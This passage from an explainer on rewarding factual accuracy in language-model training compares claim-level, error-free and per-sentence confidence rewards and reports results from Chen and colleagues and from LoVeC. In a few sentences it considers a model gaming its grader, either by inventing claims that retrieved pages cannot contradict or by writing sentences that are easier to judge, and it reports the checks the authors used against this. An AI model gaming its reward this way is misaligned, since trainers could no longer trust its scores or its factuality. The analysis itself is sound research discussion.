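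Suppose a model could include three independent claims in its answer, with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3. The table shows the average value of each reward.

| Claims included | Share of claims correct | Response free of errors | Sum over claims, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.68 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 and 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| None | – | 1.00 | 0 |

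Only the sum encourages the model to keep the 0.8 claim. Rewarding the share of correct claims favours making a single safe claim, and rewarding error-free responses favours saying nothing. Neither of these rewards detail, so training needs another way to preserve it.

### Rewarding an error-free response

Chen and colleagues compared these two rewards by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on questions that real users had asked a chatbot. For each question they stored up to ten relevant web pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then graded the responses in one of two ways:

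- For the binary reward, it compared the whole response with the eight most relevant passages and gave 1 point if it found no contradiction.
- For the claim-based reward, called VeriScore, it extracted the claims and checked each one against retrieved passages.

The false-claim rate in long answers was 45.8% with the binary reward and 51.7% with VeriScore. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. The model trained with the binary reward kept nearly as many correct claims as before, so it removed mostly false ones.

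This is a surprisingly good result for such a reward, and the KL penalty probably explains much of it. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. VeriScore's 22.8% loss is well beyond that limit, so part of the gap may come from the runs stopping at different points. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to VeriScore's sensitivity to writing style and to noise in retrieval and checking.

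The binary grader checks only for contradictions, so if the stored pages don't mention where someone was born, any invented birthplace passes. But the evaluation required the evidence to support each claim, so the lower error rate suggests that the model didn't simply switch to claims that no page could contradict.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper puts the share of false claims before training at 76.2% in the introduction but 61.9% in the results section. The comparison between the two rewards doesn't depend on that starting figure. The binary reward also did better on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where it cut the rate of false claims by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for the VeriScore reward.

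### Rewarding a confidence for each sentence

A model can also keep its doubtful sentences and mark them as doubtful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It to write a whole number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A grader scores each sentence's factual accuracy on the same scale, and the program rescales both numbers to lie between 0 and 1. With y for the accuracy and q for the confidence, a sentence earns

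1 + [y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]/R,

where R is a constant that sets the scale. The response's reward is proportional to the average over its sentences. Each sentence earns the most when q equals y, so this is a log score that allows for partly correct sentences.

A large commercial model would have been too expensive as a grader during GRPO training, so a copy of the model being trained did the grading, using search results. GPT-4o graded the final evaluation. The table shows results for Llama on three sets of topics. Only one of these, WildHallu, supplied training examples. Each cell lists the Brier score, the calibration error and the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy.

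| Method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.11 / 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.21 / 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.24 / 0.05 |
| Comparing several samples (LUQ) | 0.15 / 0.22 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.17 / 0.23 / 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on graded examples | 0.09 / 0.15 / 0.59 | 0.17 / 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.28 / 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.06 / 0.08 / 0.63 | 0.10 / 0.11 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.63 |

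LoVeC's main advantage over LUQ is that its confidence scores match actual accuracy much more closely. It ranks sentences only slightly better, and no better on PopQA, but it doesn't need extra samples and runs about 20 times faster. On WildHallu, the untrained model has the lowest calibration error, although its confidence scores barely distinguish accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

The model could have improved its scores by writing sentences that are easier to judge. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues had the models rate a fixed text. LoVeC's Brier score for biographies was 0.09, compared with 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuning, so it had learned to judge sentences it couldn't change. They also report that responses stayed as long and as accurate as before. But the training reward included a separate term for informativeness, so this doesn't show that the confidence reward alone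 would preserve detail.

Using a weak grader may have hurt performance only slightly. Zhang and colleagues also trained two versions with DPO, one using labels from GPT-4o and the other using labels from a frozen copy of the model. The version that used the frozen copy's labels did slightly worse but still beat LUQ.

LoVeC never withholds a sentence, though a developer could hide sentences with low confidence scores. Choosing the cut-off is harder than for short answers because a sentence can be partly right, and the score predicts how accurate it is. A score of 0.7 may mean a 70% chance that the whole sentence is right, or near certainty that most of it is right and one detail is wrong. The threshold λ/(1+λ) applies only to the first case.
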